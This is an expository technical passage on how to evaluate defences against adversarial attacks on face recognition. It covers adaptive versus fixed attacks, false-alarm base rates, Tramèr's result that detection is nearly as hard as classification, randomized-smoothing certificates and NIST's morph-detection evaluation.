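Researchers testing a defence have to specify what the attacker knew, how large a change the attacker could make, which attacks were left out of the defence's training, where the photographs came from, and which errors occurred at which threshold. The table gives these conditions for the 2018 and 2019 tests by Goswami and colleagues.

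| Condition | The tests by Goswami and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | None for the visible distortions. The learned perturbations came from ImageNet photographs and did not target the detector. |
| Size of the change | Fixed settings for each distortion, default strengths for the learned attacks |
| Attacks left out of training | One type at a time |
| Source of the photographs | Multi-PIE for training; PaSC, MEDS and MBGC for testing |
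| Threshold | For detection, the equal error rate of each test. For recognition, 1% FAR. |

The tests best cover new sources of photographs, since none of the test collections was used in training. They also included attacks the detector had not seen in training, but it did little better than guessing on some of them. The main gap is that the group never tested an attacker who knows about the detector and designs a perturbation to get past it.

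The limit on how much an attacker may change an image has to be small enough that the image still shows the same thing. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes a detector for handwritten digits whose designers allowed changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace a 3 with an 8.

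A defence also has to be tested with attacks that suit the task. The Carlini-Wagner attack is among the strongest against classifiers, but Massoli and colleagues found it unreliable for changing the result of a face comparison, so a face matcher that withstands it may still be easy to fool with other attacks.

Testers need to set thresholds before the attack, as Deb and colleagues do when they judge every altered face by ArcFace's similarity threshold of 0.36. An AUROC combines the results at all possible thresholds, so an operator can't tell from it how many honest travellers a gate would stop.

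### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many published detectors lost most of their accuracy when other researchers tested them against adaptive attacks, which are designed to fool the detector as well as the recognition network.

High accuracy against fixed attacks doesn't rule this out. Let $\operatorname{ok}(x+\delta)$ be 1 if the system either flags the altered photograph or still gives the right answer, and 0 otherwise. The photograph is secure only if the value is 1 for every allowed perturbation. A test tries a few of them, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_m$, and

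$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\operatorname{ok}(x+\delta)\ \le\ \min_{k=1,\dots,m}\operatorname{ok}(x+\delta_k)$$

The test measures the right-hand side, which is an upper limit on security. The true value can be anywhere between that limit and zero.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) give a good example that involves no detector in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a list of 512 numbers, and changed each face's pose, age, gender, smile and glasses within limits chosen to preserve its identity. They attacked 5,000 generated faces in a set of 100,000.

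The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong name. On ArcFace, it found one within the limits for only 3 of the 5,000 faces, so the network's accuracy under attack would appear to be 99.9%. PGD, with the same limits, lowered ArcFace's accuracy to 84.9% and that of two FaceNet models to 76.9% and 71.0%. FAB had a harder task because it tried only ten wrong names per face, but a reader who saw only its results would have badly overestimated the networks' accuracy under attack. A third attack might lower the accuracy further.

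Accuracy also depends on the number of people on file. Under PGD, it fell from around 85% with 5,000 people to around 70% with a million, so an identification test should state how many people its archive holds.

Adaptive tests give a more realistic figure, although their results also depend on how strong the attack is. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier against adaptive attacks. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, it caught fewer than half of the PGD attacks on everyday photographs and house numbers, and at 1% it caught only 22% to 29%.

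At a 5% false alarm rate, the verifier detected only 2.7% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with an $\ell_2$ bound of 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the house numbers, but 62% on STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs. Image size may explain the difference. The verifier's training attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.74 on the small images of the first two collections, but up to 5.2 on a 96 by 96 image, the original size in STL-10. The new attack was therefore larger than any training attack on the first two collections, and probably smaller than the training attacks on STL-10.

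Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector directly, checking that the perturbations stay within their limits and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector look stronger than it is.

### When attacks are rare

The layer-average detector's accuracy of 99.8% on some visible distortions, with VGG-Face on PaSC, means an error rate of 0.2% of each kind. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is an attack. Among 10,000 images, the detector flags about 20 of the 9,999 clean ones and almost certainly catches the attack. The share of alarms that are real is

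$$\frac{0.0001\times0.998}{0.0001\times0.998+0.9999\times0.002}\approx4.8\%$$

With error rates of 15%, roughly what the same detector achieved on MEDS, it would flag about 1,760 clean images for every attack it caught.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent clean images with no false alarms, because a detector that raises none on $n$ such images could still have a true rate as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A test with no false alarms on PaSC's 2,344 clean images would show only that the rate is below about 0.13%. Even that evidence would be weaker than it appears, because the images show only 293 people and so aren't fully independent.

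The rate of one attack in 10,000 images is only an assumption, and an attacker who can submit images repeatedly will raise it.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proves that detecting attacked images is as hard as classifying them correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. Researchers have often treated detection as the easier problem, since the system only has to flag an attacked image.

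Take a system that can either name a label or reject the image. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything and is right for every altered image within $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

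1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it names a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. At that distance the system never accepts a wrong label, so the label must be correct.

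The conversion also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector is robust at $\varepsilon$, but it also rejects clean images that lie close to a decision boundary.

The proof needs a distance measure under which two steps of $\varepsilon/2$ never lead further than $\varepsilon$. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the result doesn't extend to printed patches. The new classifier also has to search every image within a given distance, which is intractable for a deep network, so nobody could use it at a border gate.

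Tramèr considers the result useful anyway, because the conversion needs no extra training data. The evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already correctly classify every attacked image in CIFAR-10's training set, but they do much worse on new images. If extra computing doesn't help, a very slow classifier with record robustness would still be a breakthrough. He acknowledges that this is an unproven judgement about current methods.

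He applied the result to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the network's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared this with that of the best classifier he knew of at half the distance. The table shows the results for three types of detector also used in the face experiments.

| Detector | Images and size of attack | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
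|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian uncertainty | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distances | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

The claims made for 12 of the 14 defences implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers mentioned such an advance. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had not tested their defences against adaptive attacks. He treats their results on fixed attacks as claims about the worst case, which some of the designers may not have intended.

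The argument also applies to a face matcher, because once the photograph on file is fixed, the matcher has only two labels, match and non-match. Near-perfect detection of every harmful perturbation up to 8/255 would imply that there is a matcher, though a slow one, that withstands nearly every perturbation up to 4/255. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary face networks fail half the time at 1.1/255 to 1.8/255, so a claim of near-perfect detection would need very good evidence. The 99.8% reported on PaSC is a more modest claim, since it concerns particular visible distortions.

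### Guarantees from random noise

Certified defences avoid the problem of untested attacks by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer. Tramèr found that their results fit his theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier kept 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector kept 37% against perturbations of up to twice that size.

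Randomised smoothing is the main method for large networks, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applied it to ImageNet. The system makes thousands of copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the winning share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share stays above one half as long as

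$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and $R$ is the certified radius. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.99, the radius is 0.58. This sounds large until it is spread over the 37,632 values of a small face image, where it amounts to about three quarters of one step out of 255 per value.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the face. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the system estimates $p$ from them. If 10,000 copies all agree, $p$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, so the radius can't exceed $3.2\sigma$.

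*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified defences, reports a best certified accuracy on ImageNet of 30.4% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.0 and about 38% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255. Smoothing has improved since then, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes $\ell_\infty$ radii as inherently small for theoretical reasons.

The vote can also decide whether two images match. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) does this for perceptual hashes, short codes that help a program recognise an image after small edits. The attacker can change only the new image, not the stored one, as at a gate with a passport photograph on file. The method also makes an imperceptible change to the stored image before anyone uses it, which makes the match more stable and can increase the certified radius. A passport office could in principle do the same with enrolled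 faces.

### Guarantees for embeddings

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. They prove that if every embedding $f(x)$ has length 1, the average $g(x)$ can't move faster than a fixed rate:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2,\qquad L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

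The rate doesn't depend on the length of the embedding or on the network's design. For a matcher that accepts pairs closer than a distance $T$, it follows that no perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\big|\,T-\|g(x)-e\|_2\,\big|}{L}$$

can change the decision, where $e$ is the stored embedding. ArcFace's similarity threshold of 0.36 corresponds to a distance of 1.13. A same-person pair with a similarity of 0.70 is 0.77 apart, which leaves a gap of 0.36. With $\sigma=0.25$, $L$ is 3.19 and the certified radius is only 0.11, even if the noise doesn't bring the pair closer to the threshold. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 would give 0.45, but noise that strong would overwhelm pixel values between 0 and 1.

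Pautov and colleagues tested the method on bird species and everyday objects that were not in the network's training data. Recognising new travellers is a similar task, but they did not test faces. With a small four-layer network, certifying one bird photograph took 0.04 seconds with a setting of 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000. A large face network would be much slower.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) gives a guarantee in terms of cosine similarity. Let $\hat S$ be the average similarity between the embeddings of the clean photograph and its noisy copies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity between the smoothed embeddings of the clean and altered photographs is then at least

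$$2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

With $\hat S=0.9$, $\sigma=0.25$ and a perturbation of norm 0.1, the similarity between the clean and altered photographs is guaranteed to be at least 0.62, which is an angle of at most about 52 degrees. But a matcher compares the altered photograph with the stored one. If the clean photograph is already 46 degrees from the stored one, the altered photograph could be as far as 98 degrees away, past ArcFace's limit of 69. To protect this match, the bound would have to guarantee an angle below 23 degrees.

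For identification, *RetrievalGuard* (2022) certifies that the nearest stored image remains the nearest. The number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the embedding's length, so long embeddings are not a serious obstacle.

Another approach is to build a network with a known limit on how fast its output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, points out that standard networks without attention layers all have such a limit, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. A network with a known limit can certify an answer in a single run, without thousands of noisy copies. But the limit can be loose, like the layer-by-layer growth bound. If it is far above the changes that actually occur, the certified radius is too small to be useful.

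### The radii reached on faces

Pérez and colleagues applied smoothing to ArcFace and the two FaceNet models. They added the noise to StyleGAN's controls for pose, age, gender, smile and glasses instead of to the pixels. They ran the certification on 500 generated identities, with 10,000 samples each. Certified accuracy was "remarkably low" within the limits meant to preserve identity.

The conclusion that stronger attacks could fool these networks goes further than the evidence. A missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists, because the proof may be too weak. Also, the certificates apply to the smoothed networks, while the PGD results are for the ordinary ones.

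These radii measure changes to StyleGAN's controls, so they can't be compared with the sizes of pixel perturbations. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes the same point about sound, where adding noise to the waveform supports a different guarantee from adding it to features computed from the waveform.

For pixels, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports average $\ell_2$ radii of 1.65 and 2.15 for two versions of its method on 100 face images of 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 0.82 for an older method. A change of 2.15 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by about 5/255, which is a much larger radius than in the examples above. However, the network estimated age, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.75 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Coarse features that survive such noise may be enough to estimate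 an age, but probably not to tell two similar people apart.

None of the pixel guarantees cover large visible changes. Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019) point out in *Adversarial Image Translation* that an attacker can exceed any small certified radius by adding glasses or make-up to a photograph, while people still recognise the face.

### Public evaluations

Teams in the 2025 competition organised by Tremoço and colleagues could not train on the answers because the test set was hidden. But the images were presumably the same for every team, so the results measure performance against fixed attacks.

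NIST's FATE MORPH evaluation covers a different threat: morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can match the same passport. The forger doesn't need to calculate how each pixel affects a network or have anyone wear a mask in front of the camera. A detector that finds morphs may therefore miss adversarial perturbations, and vice versa.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the most accurate recognisers are still highly susceptible to morphs, although their ordinary error rates have fallen markedly over seven years. NIST adds new kinds of morph as they appear, and detectors that examine a single photograph still have difficulty with unfamiliar ones.

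One of the leading detectors, which compares the suspect photograph with a second one, catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred. If one photograph in 10,000 were a morph, the detector would wrongly flag about 139 genuine photographs for each morph it caught. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged photographs afterwards.
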